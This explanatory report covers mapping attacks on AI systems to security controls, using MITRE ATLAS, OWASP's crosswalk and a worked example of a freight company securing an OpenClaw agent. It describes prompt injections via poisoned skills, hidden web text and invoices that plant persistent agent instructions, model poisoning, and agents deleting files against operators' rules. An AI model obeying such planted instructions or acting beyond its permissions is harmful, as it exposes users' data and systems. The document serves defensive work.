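Kressel and colleagues also link AML.T0020 to model poisoning, which covers changes to a model's code, learned parameters, training objective or training data. That row lists only one control, SR-3, on managing risks from suppliers, and lists it only under the model.

In the paragraph beside the control numbers, Kressel and colleagues recommend controlling access to models and data, testing continually, and recording what normal performance looks like, but the row lists no control for any of these. A team that worked only from the control numbers would therefore review its suppliers but might never restrict who can overwrite the model file, a restriction that does appear in the row on loss of models. According to the residual-risk entry, there are so many ways to poison a model, and they are so incompletely known, that "attacks may be undetected even with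 vigilant monitoring and testing".

These two rows show why coverage is a weak measure. Coverage is the share of catalogued techniques for which a team records at least one control or detection. By that measure, a team whose only control is a supplier review has covered AML.T0020 as fully as a team with all six controls from the data-poisoning row.

### Attacks that came later

SAFE-AI includes a copy of the ATLAS table from early 2025, which has 14 tactics. This version predates most of the agent techniques, which MITRE was still adding in February 2026, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Its closest technique to an attack on an agent's tools is LLM Plugin Compromise.

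The finance team that worried about altered tool descriptions will therefore not find AI Agent Tool Poisoning in SAFE-AI, but it will find a row on insecure plugins. One of the controls in that row is CM-5, which restricts who can make changes. Under CM-5, the assessor asks how the organisation authorises changes to a chat plugin, which is very close to the approval step the team was considering.

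SP 800-53 controls are so general that an old mapping can still lead to a sensible control for a new attack. The questions go out of date faster. The ones about plugins cover permissions, authorised changes and malicious code, but an assessor today would also want one about instructions hidden in a tool's description.

### OWASP's crosswalk

A company with customers in several countries may have to account for the same control under several sets of rules. A crosswalk, which maps one published framework to another, saves the company from working out the links each time.

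OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, published on 1 September 2026, links 51 weaknesses in AI systems to controls in 25 frameworks. The weaknesses come from four lists, and the frameworks include NIST and ISO standards, the EU AI Act and ATLAS. OWASP suggests using the crosswalk to find the controls for a given risk and to look for gaps. An earlier edition, from April, had 41 weaknesses from three lists and 20 frameworks, according to *GenAI Security Crosswalk* by Guilherme Junior, who leads the project. Guilherme Junior explains that every file in the crosswalk shows which controls from one framework address a given weakness.

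Prompt injection, which is LLM01 in OWASP's list for language models, shows how this works in the April edition. A company that sells cloud services to the US government would open the file for FedRAMP, the programme that approves such services, which groups controls by SP 800-53 family, such as access control or system integrity. A second file lists the matching ATLAS techniques, with references to real incidents, and a third lists obligations under the EU AI Act by article. The company can also search a collection of 50 incidents for those filed under LLM01.

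Next, it can run tests. The project includes ready-made attacks for LLM01 that work with three testing tools. For one of these, the project sets a 5% threshold for the stage that injects instructions, presumably the share of attacks that may succeed before the system fails the test. The crosswalk goes one step further than SAFE-AI, which stops at the interview. But SAFE-AI is more precise about the controls. For prompt injections that arrive through a web page or another outside source, it lists six individual SP 800-53 controls and assigns all of them to the platform.

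A team that uses the crosswalk should note which edition it used. The April files refer to the 2025 edition of the list for language models, and OWASP published a new edition in August 2026.

### Relevant is not the same as sufficient

A crosswalk can show that a relevant control exists. It can't show that the control is enough, or even that a company has it.

The April edition's web app offers to score a company's coverage in 60 seconds. The user ticks the frameworks the company follows, and the app shows the gaps. Guilherme Junior labels a score "Self-Assessed" if it rests on ticked boxes alone. To earn the top label, "Tool-Validated", a company must upload evidence, such as test results, for at least 20 weaknesses. The edition lists 41, so a company with the top label may have no evidence for just over half of them.

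*CSA AICM v1 / Coverage Analysis*, from Open Security Architecture, handles the problem better by listing the gaps in each match. It compares SP 800-53 with the AI controls of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. One entry matches the Alliance's requirement to the SP 800-53 controls on developer testing, penetration testing and software integrity. The gap listed there is that the Alliance also calls for people to attack the AI itself, for example by trying to inject prompts or extract the model. A company that hires penetration testers for its website every year could truthfully claim the matching SP 800-53 control even if no one had ever tried a prompt injection.

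Even this crosswalk needs checking. Its entry on protecting an AI system's cache (stored results that the system reuses) describes a gap in tracing where models and training data came from, which has little to do with caches.

Such errors are easy to miss because there is usually no official answer to compare a crosswalk with. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that a language model can produce a complete mapping in minutes, with a plausible reason for every link, but no trusted source has published a correct mapping between the Alliance's controls and NIST's to check it against. A later section covers how often assessors agree and the formulas some of them use to score a link. Another covers whether the mapped controls stop attacks.

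### Controls shared with a supplier

Most organisations get their models from someone else, so many of these controls are provided partly by the supplier and partly by the organisation. NIST calls a control common if many systems in an organisation share it, and hybrid if a system inherits part of it and must provide the rest. Kressel and colleagues expect controls on AI services to be mostly hybrid. They want teams that are assigning and documenting controls to work out exactly which parts the supplier provides and which parts the team must provide itself.

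Suppose the invoice company stops training its own model and rents one. The supplier now guards the model file and vets the training data. The company still decides which of its staff and agents can use the model, what information they send it, and what happens after the model passes an invoice. Neither side will check for poisoned data if each assumes the other is doing it.

The company can't do much of that checking itself. Kressel and colleagues point out that suppliers train commercial language models on huge, poorly described datasets, so buyers have little or no way to judge the risk. The company can review its supplier (SR-6) and require it by contract to report any compromise (SR-8). The company can also keep running its own test set, which needs only the model's answers. However, the supplier may not know about a compromise, which Kressel and colleagues list as a residual risk.

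Customers also need protection from changes they didn't ask for. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, has a control called model version pinning, which requires an application to stay on a specific model version that the customer has tested. Without it, a supplier's update could suddenly change how the model treats invoices. However, pinning also delays any security fixes in newer versions until the customer has tested those versions, and it works only while the supplier keeps the old version running.

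OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative* labels each mitigation "Buy", "Build" or "Both", so a company that buys its AI can skip advice that only a developer could follow. The labels can't determine who is responsible for each mitigation under a particular contract.

The supplier can record who opened the model file, and the customer can record which employee or agent sent a request. They may need both records to investigate a suspected theft of the model, so the contract should specify how long the supplier will keep its logs and how quickly it will hand them over.

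## The workflow from a threat report to a tested control

A published mapping gives a team a list of controls that might help. The team still has to work out which attacks could happen to its own system, put controls in place, and check that they work. MITRE's investigations, software and advice on red teams cover most of this work between them. It falls into nine steps:

| Step | Input | Decision | Output | Usual role |
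|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List AI systems | Accounts, settings, interviews with staff | What can each system read, change and send? | Inventory and sketch of data flows | System owner |
| 2. Collect and grade reports | Advisories, case studies, databases | Which accounts are first-hand and current? | Short list of graded reports | Threat analyst |
| 3. Extract behaviours | Graded reports | Which technique fits each thing the attacker did? | Identifiers, each with its supporting passage | Threat analyst, with a second reader |
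| 4. Drop what doesn't apply | Identifiers and inventory | Could this happen here? | Shorter list, with reasons for each omission | Threat analyst and system owner |
| 5. Choose controls | Shorter list | What would prevent, detect or contain each attack? | Draft mapping | Security architect and AI engineer |
| 6. Assign owners and dates | Draft mapping | Who can make the change, and by when? | Work plan | Security manager |
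| 7. Test by emulation | Working controls | Does the attack still succeed? | Test records and fixes | Red team |
| 8. Record residual risk | Test records | Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Signed risk entry | Business owner |
| 9. Repeat | New catalogue releases, changes to the system | Which rows are affected? | Revised mapping | Threat analyst |

In a small company one person may do several of these jobs. It still helps if the person who tests a control isn't the one who built it.

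### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot, is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through ordinary chat apps. It can read files, run commands and use other online services. Users extend it by installing "skills", packages of instructions and code that anyone can share through a public registry.

Security researchers found several ways to attack it in early 2026. MITRE (2026) investigated four of them and published the results on 9 February, six days after the latest one:

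- On 25 January a researcher reported hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The researcher read stored passwords and keys for other services, and gained full control of the container (a sealed-off environment on the computer) in which an agent was running.
- On 26 January the same researcher published a skill with a hidden instruction in it, which made agents run a command of the researcher's choosing.
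- On 1 February a security company showed that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the whole computer.
- On 3 February the AI security company HiddenLayer showed that hidden text on a web page could plant lasting instructions in the agent, after which an attacker could send it orders.

MITRE's team matched the steps of these attacks to ATLAS techniques and drew them as a graph. Sundar (2026) writes in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that the purpose was to find chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. The most common techniques were prompt injection, use of the agent's own tools, and changes to the agent's configuration.

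MITRE lists mitigations for most of the techniques it found. For malicious links, container escapes and changes to the agent's configuration, it lists only "Still Under Investigation". The last gap matters because configuration changes are among the most common techniques in the four attacks.

MITRE also reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but notes that all the techniques had already worked elsewhere. MITRE probably means that the seven were new to ATLAS. Escape to Host, for example, which MITRE added to ATLAS that January, has a counterpart in ATT&CK.

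### Listing what the agent can reach

Tarn Logistics is an invented freight company whose twelve planners share one OpenClaw agent. The agent reads customers' emails, saves their attachments to a shared folder, sends replies, and looks up port notices on the web. In September 2026, Tarn's two security staff read MITRE's report and want to know what to do about it.

They begin with their own system. For red-team exercises, MITRE recommends writing down a system's users, sensitive data and connected resources, then drawing its data flows and the points where a person makes a decision. The same drawing is useful for choosing controls. Tarn's drawing shows that anyone can give the agent text to read by writing to the mailbox.

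The inventory also reveals that the agent can run commands on its computer, which no planner has ever needed, and that it can open every mailbox in the company because somebody set it up with an administrator's login.

The team also looks for other copies of OpenClaw. The monitoring company Flare warns in *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* that unauthorised installations could let data leave a company unnoticed. If a planner has installed a private copy on a laptop, controls on the shared agent won't protect that copy.

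### Grading the reports

A threat report can be wrong, out of date, or accurate about an attack that doesn't matter to the reader. An analyst grades a report by asking who saw the attack, what evidence they give, whether anyone else has found the same thing, and what the writer stands to gain.

MITRE's OpenClaw report summarises other people's research, so Tarn's analyst reads the originals. HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* is a first-hand account of the web page attack, and is good evidence that the attack works, though not that criminals use it. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes similar results, in which instructions hidden in outside content made lasting changes to the agent. Both companies sell AI security, so they have the same reason to publicise such attacks. But two teams found much the same weakness, and Tarn can test for it.

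Checking the original sources matters most for numbers. MITRE's February report mentions more than 4,000 downloads of the poisoned skill within an hour, but its July data records 16 people who downloaded and ran the skill in its first eight hours. The larger number probably came from the registry's download counter, which the researcher seems to have found a way to inflate. Using it to estimate how many people fall for such skills would give a figure that is far too high.

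Security companies publish quickly, and sometimes they have evidence of crime that researchers' demonstrations can't provide. Conscia reports 341 malicious skills in OpenClaw's registry, about 12% of the total, and most of them installed a program that steals data from Macs. Later scans found more than 800. That gives Tarn a better reason to worry about skills than MITRE's case did. Flare's claim of widespread exploitation may be true, but its report ends with an advertisement for its own monitoring service, so Tarn should look for the logs or malware samples behind the claim before spending money in response.

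AI laboratories can see how people use their models, so they have evidence that nobody else has and that outsiders can't easily check. Much of it concerns attackers who use AI as a tool, as in the year of cases that Guru and colleagues sorted at Anthropic. This evidence is less useful to a company that wants to protect its own AI system.

ATLAS case studies are easier to compare, since MITRE writes them all in the same format and labels each one an exercise, if researchers ran it, or an incident, if attackers did. An incident needn't have harmed anyone, so a team has to read the case to learn whether the attack succeeded. One incident involves malware containing a prompt injection meant to fool AI malware scanners, but the injection didn't work on the models that researchers tried. In another, somebody slipped instructions to delete users' files into a release of Amazon's coding assistant,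 but a syntax error kept the instructions from running.

### How reliable the databases are

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) reviews the public sources that a company could use to track attacks on AI. It rates ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, as the most mature and reliable.

By March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents. Nearly every entry has a date, a description and the organisation alleged to have deployed the system. Contributors are much less consistent about filling in the more analytical fields, such as the attacker's intent or the cause of the failure. Tarn therefore can't reliably use a search to exclude the many incidents that weren't attacks, such as when a self-driving car killed a pedestrian or face recognition contributed to a wrongful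 arrest.

Krawczyk and colleagues find the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) promising but short of contributors. They counted 10 reports and 40 vulnerabilities, none of the vulnerabilities dated after 2023. AVID concentrates on faults that arise during development, and not all of them are security faults. In the example Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce, a model's reading of a neutral sentence changed with the country named in it. The general CVE register of software flaws is more useful to Tarn, because Tarn can check its own version of OpenClaw against the affected versions.

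These ratings come from a literature review. Krawczyk and colleagues didn't check a sample of entries against the original events, so "reliable" seems to mean something closer to well organised and well maintained. The ratings are still useful, but they don't replace checking the report a team is about to act on.

### Indicators for models and datasets

An indicator of compromise for a malicious model can look much like one for ordinary malware. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce several from an investigation of models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. These indicators include hashes of the model files, the names of the repositories that held them, and an internet address associated with them. Some of the files use the pickle format, which can run code on the computer of anyone who loads the model. A company can compare the hash of every model file it downloads with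 a list of known malicious hashes before anyone opens the file.

Attackers can change a model's hash as easily as any other file's. Krawczyk and colleagues therefore discuss similarity hashing, which gives similar files similar codes. The distance between two codes of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. For example, 10110010 and 10110110 have a distance of one, so their files are probably closely related. Some methods compute the code from the raw file, while others compute it from features extracted from the model, such as its weights or the layout of its layers.

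Datasets can have indicators too. Besides the hash of a known bad file, Krawczyk and colleagues suggest looking for unusual patterns in the data and for altered training scripts. These are harder to use because someone has to decide what counts as unusual.

Similarity has a drawback for models because people build many harmless ones by adjusting the same few popular models. A poisoned copy of a popular model will closely resemble many harmless copies, so a match is a reason to look more closely but can't prove that a model is malicious. Krawczyk and colleagues leave designing and testing AI-specific indicators to future work, and they find few documented cases of malicious models to draw on.

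Tarn rents its model and downloads no weights, so it can skip most of this. It can still check the hashes of its five installed skills against any published list of malicious ones.

### From a sentence to an identifier

Next, the analyst searches the graded reports for actions the attacker took. For each action, the analyst copies the sentence that describes it, picks an ATLAS technique, and asks the second team member to check the choice.

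HiddenLayer, for example, describes a web page that makes OpenClaw install an "attacker-controlled set of instructions in its HEARTBEAT.md file". These instructions become part of the agent's later prompts. Tarn's analyst chooses AML.T0081, Modify AI Agent Configuration, which includes changes to an agent's standing instructions. The analyst's colleague would have chosen AML.T0080, AI Agent Context Poisoning, because the file works somewhat like a memory. Both choices are reasonable, and a later section covers how often assessors disagree. Because they are both looking at the same sentence, the two are at least arguing about the same event. They settle on AML.T0081 because it leads more directly to the question of who may write to the file.

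Some ATLAS entries include guidance on how to distinguish related techniques. In the entry on poisoned data that an agent's tools fetch, MITRE explains that content taken directly from an attacker's website may belong under Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078). Text that arrives through a public-facing application, such as email, may also count as Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093). Tarn therefore records web pages and customer mail under different numbers, even if the hidden text is identical. This is useful because Tarn will need a separate filter for each.

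The technique's number is worth recording as well as its name. MITRE's February table gives only names and calls the email technique "Prompt Smuggling", but a search for that name in the July data won't find the entry.

### Recording the chain in Attack Flow

A list of identifiers leaves out the order of events and what each step made possible. Attack Flow, a free format and drawing tool from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, records both. An analyst draws a block for each action, labels it with a technique, and connects it to the actions that follow. Other blocks record conditions, such as "the agent is allowed to run commands", or join several paths into one.

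Both software and people can read the resulting file. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Overview* suggests several uses, including finding gaps in a company's controls, finding choke points where a defence would interrupt many attacks, and planning realistic tests. Oeltjenbruns's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection* diagrams HiddenLayer's attack in this format and cites HiddenLayer's article and the ATLAS case study.

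Tarn's own drawing starts with two entrances, customer mail and web pages. Both lead to a prompt injection and then to a call to one of the agent's tools. From there, one path leads to changed instructions and another to stolen data leaving by email. Because every harmful path passes through a tool call, a check there is more useful to Tarn than a better filter at either entrance.

Version 4 of Attack Flow came out in July 2026 and added support for ATLAS. *Attack Flow* (Cunningham and Robbins, 2026) describes tags that a team can put on each step, for example to record that it detected the activity, that a fix is still missing, or that somebody has validated the fix. The team can then use the diagram to track its progress.

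The new version can also use AI to draft a flow from a web page or PDF, and a separate model suggests ATT&CK techniques that often occur alongside those already in the flow. Cunningham and Robbins expect analysts to check the results against the source. A suggested technique is only a guess about what the report may have left out, so if an analyst accepts it without a supporting passage, the team may build a control against a technique the attacker didn't use.

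### Deciding what to leave out

Tarn now has more techniques than it can address, so it considers its exposure to each one, the access an attacker would need, and the level of evidence.

Tarn has reason to keep prompt injection on the list because its agent reads mail from strangers all day. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, points out that agents that deal with the public are more exposed to untrusted inputs. For the open control panels, Tarn scans its own network from outside, confirms that nobody can reach its panel, and sets that route aside.

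Some techniques require an attacker to gain access first. For example, tampering with a user's chat history requires the user's login tokens or direct access to the chat window. Tarn handles this technique through its existing work on protecting logins.

MITRE's report uses the level of evidence for an attack as a stand-in for its likelihood. Filtering by evidence removes nothing from the February list, because every technique there has at least been demonstrated. Filtering the rest of ATLAS this way could remove too much. MITRE rates AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning as only Feasible, yet any customer could try it on Tarn by attaching a document that the agent files and later reads. Tarn keeps the technique and plans to test it along with the other hidden instructions.

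Tarn puts the one-click attack on its list of techniques set aside. The attack relied on a flaw, CVE-2026-25253, that OpenClaw's developers fixed in version 2026.1.29, according to Conscia, and Tarn runs a later version. The entry covers only this flaw, because somebody may find another malicious link that works. The update also doesn't rule out an escape from the container, since an attacker who changes the agent's settings through a prompt injection might get out that way. Tarn therefore still considers an escape when it decides where the agent should run.

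### Controls that prevent, detect and contain

One mitigation that MITRE's report lists for prompt injection is restricting the agent's tools when it handles untrusted data. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a version that a team can check, in which software compares every tool call with a written policy before the call runs. The comparison takes into account which agent is calling and on whose behalf. Under Tarn's policy, once mail or web text has entered a session, the agent can't run commands, and a planner must approve any outgoing message.

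An attacker may try to wait out such a rule. ATLAS has an entry for instructions that take effect later, for example at the user's next request, when the agent may no longer treat the conversation as risky. A researcher demonstrated this against Google's Gemini in February 2024. Tarn therefore keeps its restrictions on until someone closes the session and the agent starts afresh.

If planners had to approve every action, they would soon click "yes" without looking. MITRE advises matching the amount of approval to the consequences of the action, so Tarn lets the agent file documents without approval and requires approval only before anything leaves the company.

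The February report offers no mitigation for changes to the agent's configuration, so Tarn has to devise its own control. The agent can read its instruction files but not write to them, and the security team gets an alert whenever a file changes. This will annoy some planners, because they can no longer tell the agent to adjust its own standing instructions.

To contain an attack that gets through, Tarn replaces the administrator's login with an account that can open only one mailbox and one folder. It also moves the agent to a separate machine that holds nothing else of value, which limits the damage from an escape even though Tarn has no specific control against escapes. For skills, AWS recommends that agents use only tools that have passed a documented security review and are registered at a fixed version. Tarn reviews its five skills, removes two that nobody uses, and blocks new installations.

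An agency that has to follow SP 800-53 would add control numbers at this point, perhaps using SAFE-AI. Tarn doesn't have to follow it and writes its controls in plain words.

Each control then needs an owner who has the authority to make the change. Google's *Controls* helps by listing who can implement each control as well as the risks it addresses. For example, techniques for protecting personal data during training are a job for the organisation that creates the model, so Tarn could not have implemented them itself.

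Owners also need deadlines, and the company needs a temporary control in the meantime. Tarn's engineer needs until 2 October to build the check on tool calls, so Tarn switches off the agent's ability to send mail until then.

### Testing by emulation

Tarn now tests its controls by threat emulation, which means reproducing a known attack in a safe setting. The Secure AI playbooks for prompt injection against a chatbot show how to make such a test repeatable. According to Cunningham and Dotter, the playbooks' code runs on Ansible, a tool that carries out a written list of set-up steps on one or more computers, so a tester can rebuild the same test system later.

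A chatbot playbook covers only part of the testing Tarn needs. Testers can often tell whether an attack on a chatbot worked by reading its answer, but an agent may answer politely after sending a file to a stranger. Tarn's testers therefore also have to check the mail log, the shared folder and the instruction files.

In July 2026 MITRE added "AI Red Team" to its list of mitigations, with advice on running an exercise. Before starting, the testers should agree which accounts, data and techniques they may use, what counts as success, and when they must stop. Afterwards they should remove anything they planted, including persistent instructions. Tarn builds a copy of its agent with a fake mailbox and folder. The test attack is an email with a hidden instruction to send a harmless marked file to an address the testers own.

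The testers first run the attack with the new controls switched off. If it fails, a later pass would not show that the controls work. In Tarn's hypothetical test, the agent sends the file in 11 of 20 attempts with the controls off, and nothing leaves in 20 attempts with them on.

Twenty attempts is a small test. An attack that works 14% of the time will fail 20 times in a row in about one of every 20 such tests (0.86 to the power of 20 is about 0.05). To be equally confident that the success rate is below 1%, Tarn would need around 300 failures in a row. That's practical because emulation is easy to automate, but the result would apply only to this attack. A later section covers attackers who adapt to the defence.

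The testers then vary the attack. MITRE mentions instructions hidden in images, screenshots and invoices. The freight company receives scanned invoices every day, so the testers hide the instruction in one, and the agent tries to send the file. The check holds the message for approval, as it should, but in 2 of 10 trials the planner approves it without opening the attachment. Tarn changes the approval screen to show the recipient's address and the first page of every attachment, and the testers repeat the trials.

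Public collections of prompt injections can supply more variety, although their quality varies a lot. Krawczyk and colleagues report that HiddenLayer doesn't recommend HackAPrompt, which has 602,000 examples but no labels. HiddenLayer does recommend a much smaller set of 5,000 examples, 60% of which are harmless. Tarn needs harmless examples as well, because a control that holds up every ordinary email will soon be switched off.

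### The finished mapping and the remaining risk

In Tarn's finished mapping, the techniques and the evidence are real, and the rest is invented:

| ATLAS technique | Evidence | Tarn's control | Owner and date | Result and residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0093 and AML.T0078, hidden instructions in mail and web pages | HiddenLayer, Zenity Labs | Prevent: no commands, and no outgoing mail without approval, once outside text is in the session | AI engineer, 2 October | No mail left in 20 attempts. A planner may still approve a bad message |
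| AML.T0081, Modify AI Agent Configuration | HiddenLayer | Prevent: agent can't write to its instruction files. Detect: alert on any change | IT administrator, 25 September | Write attempt failed and a test change set off the alert. An administrator's account could still change the files |
| AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | MITRE | Contain: access to one mailbox and one folder | IT administrator, 18 September | Agent couldn't open other mailboxes. Customers' shipping documents remain within reach |
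| AML.T0010, AI Supply Chain Compromise, through skills | MITRE, Conscia | Prevent: reviewed skills only, at fixed versions | Security analyst, 25 September | Unreviewed skill failed to install. A reviewer may miss a hidden instruction |
| AML.T0011, User Execution, through a malicious link | MITRE, Conscia | Set aside: the installed version includes the fix for the known flaw | Security analyst, at every OpenClaw update | Not tested. Reopen if anyone reports a new flaw of this kind |

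Tarn's head of operations, who would have to explain a leak to customers, reads the last column and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The entry should describe a possible event in words the head of operations understands. "A customer's email could make the agent misfile another customer's documents" is easier to judge than "residual prompt injection risk: medium". The head of operations accepts the misfiling risk for six months, provided the team keeps daily backups of the folder.

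### When to repeat the work

A mapping goes out of date when the catalogue or the system changes. If Tarn had done all this in February, it would have had several reasons to revise its mapping by August. MITRE had reclassified data destruction through an agent's tools from Demonstrated to Realized, which would have strengthened the case for backups. MITRE had also expanded its advice on agents' memory, and now recommends recording where each memory came from and keeping earlier versions to restore. This addresses a weakness from the February report, which found that OpenClaw stored web content and users' commands the same way, without marking which to trust.

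On 13 October, eleven days after Tarn's last deadline, MITRE releases version 20 of ATT&CK, which adds new AI-related techniques. Tarn doesn't have to start again. The analyst compares the new entries with the inventory, notes that most don't affect the agent, and spends an afternoon on the rest.

Changes at Tarn are easier to miss, because nobody publishes release notes for them. A planner may ask for a new skill, or the supplier may replace the model. A different model may respond differently to the same hidden text, so the engineer reruns the saved attacks before the planners start using the new model. MITRE recommends turning confirmed failures into regression tests, which a team reruns after every change to check that old faults haven't returned, and Tarn now uses the scanned invoice as one of these tests.

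### Where teams stop short

Good figures on where teams abandon this work are hard to find, but people who work with defenders describe some common stopping points. Cunningham and Robbins complain that defenders too often deal with one technique at a time and so don't see how the steps of an attack fit together. Missing logs, which CyberDefenders pointed out, are another obstacle.

Teams are probably most tempted to stop when the table is complete, before anyone has tested the controls in it. Two of the Center's case studies, which it lists alongside Sundar's post, cover this problem in Windows security. One examined 144 detection rules and found that their links to ATT&CK didn't show how deep or how good the detection was. The other, based on the behaviour of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, found that high coverage of techniques can hide gaps in how a company has deployed its defences. Neither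 is about AI, but the same thing could easily have happened at Tarn. Its table listed an approval step against data theft before the testers sent the scanned invoice, and only the test revealed that planners were approving attachments they hadn't opened.

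## The case for starting from a baseline set of controls

Tarn's security staff learned that their agent had an administrator's login only after they read MITRE's report and began listing what the agent could access. If Tarn had routinely reviewed the permissions of every new system, it would probably have found the login before the planners sent the agent their first message.

A review of that kind is a typical baseline control. The team puts the standard set in place first, then goes through a catalogue such as ATLAS to see what it has missed. The main difference from threat-informed defence is that the team keeps a control that no reported attack justifies, unless somebody can explain why the system doesn't need it.

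### New attacks and accidents

A general control can sometimes protect the first victim of a new attack method, which no catalogue lists yet. If least privilege limits an agent's account to one mailbox, an attacker who takes over that account can read only that mailbox, however new the method. But a control helps only against attacks that need what it restricts, so least privilege wouldn't stop someone from altering a photograph to make a model misread it.

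Baselines also deal with harm that no attacker caused. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the fifth revision of SP 800-53, covers human errors, natural disasters and structural failures as well as hostile attacks. The controls NIST proposes for its first AI overlay include automatic voltage controls. A power surge can ruin a training run, but a team is unlikely to think of voltage controls by reading about attackers.

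AI systems also have accidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) counts harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as AI incidents, along with attacks and misuse. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is about agents that break their operator's rules when neither the operator nor an attacker has told them to. An agent that misreads a request and deletes a folder does as much damage as one that follows a hidden instruction to delete it. Denying the agent permission to delete anything helps in both cases.

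### Ordinary weaknesses

Many attacks on AI systems begin with faults that any network administrator would recognise. A researcher was able to read passwords stored in OpenClaw control panels because the owners had left the panels open to the internet. TeamPCP got into software pipelines with stolen logins.

The ShadowRay attacks on Ray's unprotected job system are another example. They show the value of following what attackers do, but they support starting from a baseline at least as strongly. A company that required every service to check who is using it could have put a login in front of the job system before the attacks began, without having to settle whether Ray was flawed.

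NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), a set of slides for outside experts, argues that the controls for AI systems will "largely be similar" to those for any software. This is a judgement about how AI systems are built, and NIST doesn't support it with a count of incidents. The evidence from control lists is mixed. Most of the controls that SAFE-AI marks as potentially affected by AI were already in NIST's baselines. But of the 11 controls that NIST has worked out in detail for predictive AI, six are outside the baseline it expects organisations to have already. Ordinary security probably covers much of what an AI system needs but leaves a substantial remainder to add.

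### Audits and small organisations

An auditor of a threat-informed plan has to judge whether the team read the right reports and was right to set some attacks aside, as Tarn did with the malicious link. With a baseline, the auditor and the company work from the same list, and the auditor can ask about each entry in turn. Assessors can reuse NIST's existing assessment guidelines for SP 800-53 for AI systems.

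Baseline sets of controls are useful to regulators because their examiners need questions they can ask at every company. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates US national banks, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI (OCC, 2026). The framework includes sections on auditability and internal audit, and an illustrative set of controls.

A baseline also suits organisations that have no threat analyst. Tarn's workflow involves an analyst in four of its nine steps, and a clinic with one general IT worker can't do that work. With a baseline, the people who write the standard read the research once for all the organisations that use it.

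NIST's overlays may not help that clinic much, though. NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation using them already has a security programme, a risk management process, and the SP 800-53 baseline for moderate-impact systems, which has more than 200 entries. The clinic would do better with a shorter standard, or with a supplier that follows one.

### What an overlay is

SP 800-53 has over a thousand controls and control enhancements (additions that make a control stricter or more specific), and no organisation needs them all. NIST therefore publishes three security baselines drawn from it, for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. The baselines are meant for computer systems in general.

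An overlay is a selection of SP 800-53 controls adjusted for one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay's writers can change a control to address an unusual risk and add guidance on how to apply it. They can also set parameters, the values that SP 800-53 leaves for each organisation to fill in, such as how often to do something.

NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as "fully-specified sets" of controls and guidance, so a team that uses one should have fewer decisions to make than a team working from the full catalogue. Overlays are voluntary, and NIST says organisations can use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like.

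### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST published its plan for AI overlays in August 2025. It called the project COSAiS, for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, and renamed it COSIS in October 2026 after the executive order on "Super Intelligence". NIST lists five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which estimates outcomes from past data
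- using a single agent
- using several agents that work together
- developing AI systems

NIST began with predictive AI. Its January 2026 outline gives two examples, a system that predicts when machines will need repair and one that screens job applicants' CVs. The outline covers 11 controls in detail and proposes another 48.

One of the 11 is RA-5, on scanning systems for known vulnerabilities. The outline adjusts it like this:

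| Part of the entry | Content for predictive AI |
|---|---|
| Already in the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| When it applies | Continuously |
| Assumption | The organisation can build on the scanning it already does |
| Parameter: how often to scan | When the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals the organisation sets according to risk |
| Added guidance | Extend scanning to machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries, changing computing resources and model files |
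| Related attacks | NISTAML.024 and NISTAML.026, from NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI |

If the invoice company counts its monthly retraining as a significant change, this could mean a scan after each retraining. The scan might find an outdated library with a known flaw. It would not detect that somebody had labelled fake invoices "genuine", so the company would still need the checks on its training data.

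NIST fills in a parameter for only one of the 11 controls, RA-5. For the other ten it only adds guidance, and it doesn't change the wording of any requirement. So far, then, the overlay mostly explains how to apply existing controls to AI. That fits NIST's view that AI needs largely the same controls as other software, and it should make the overlay easier to adopt. But a company could meet the wording of a control while ignoring the guidance, which contains most of the material on AI.

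The project is well behind its original schedule. NIST first hoped to release a draft overlay for public comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved this to the quarter ending in June. In May, NIST's Victoria Pillitteri expected the predictive overlay that summer and the one for agents by early autumn, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). By early December 2026, the project's page still listed no draft overlay, only the concept paper and the January outline. NIST had planned to finish the series in 2027.

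The delay matters most for agents. Many of the newest attacks target them, but NIST put them last in its planned order of release. NIST has plenty of material to work with, including more than 500 responses to a public request for information on agent security. A company already using an agent can apply the general SP 800-53 controls but has to adapt them itself.

### Three other baselines

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, is less specific than an overlay. The Profile, now called the Cyber SI Profile, builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which lists results that an organisation should achieve but lets the organisation choose the controls. One such result is managing the identities and credentials of its users, services and hardware. Only one of the Profile's three areas, securing AI systems, concerns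 AI as a target. The other two are using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI.

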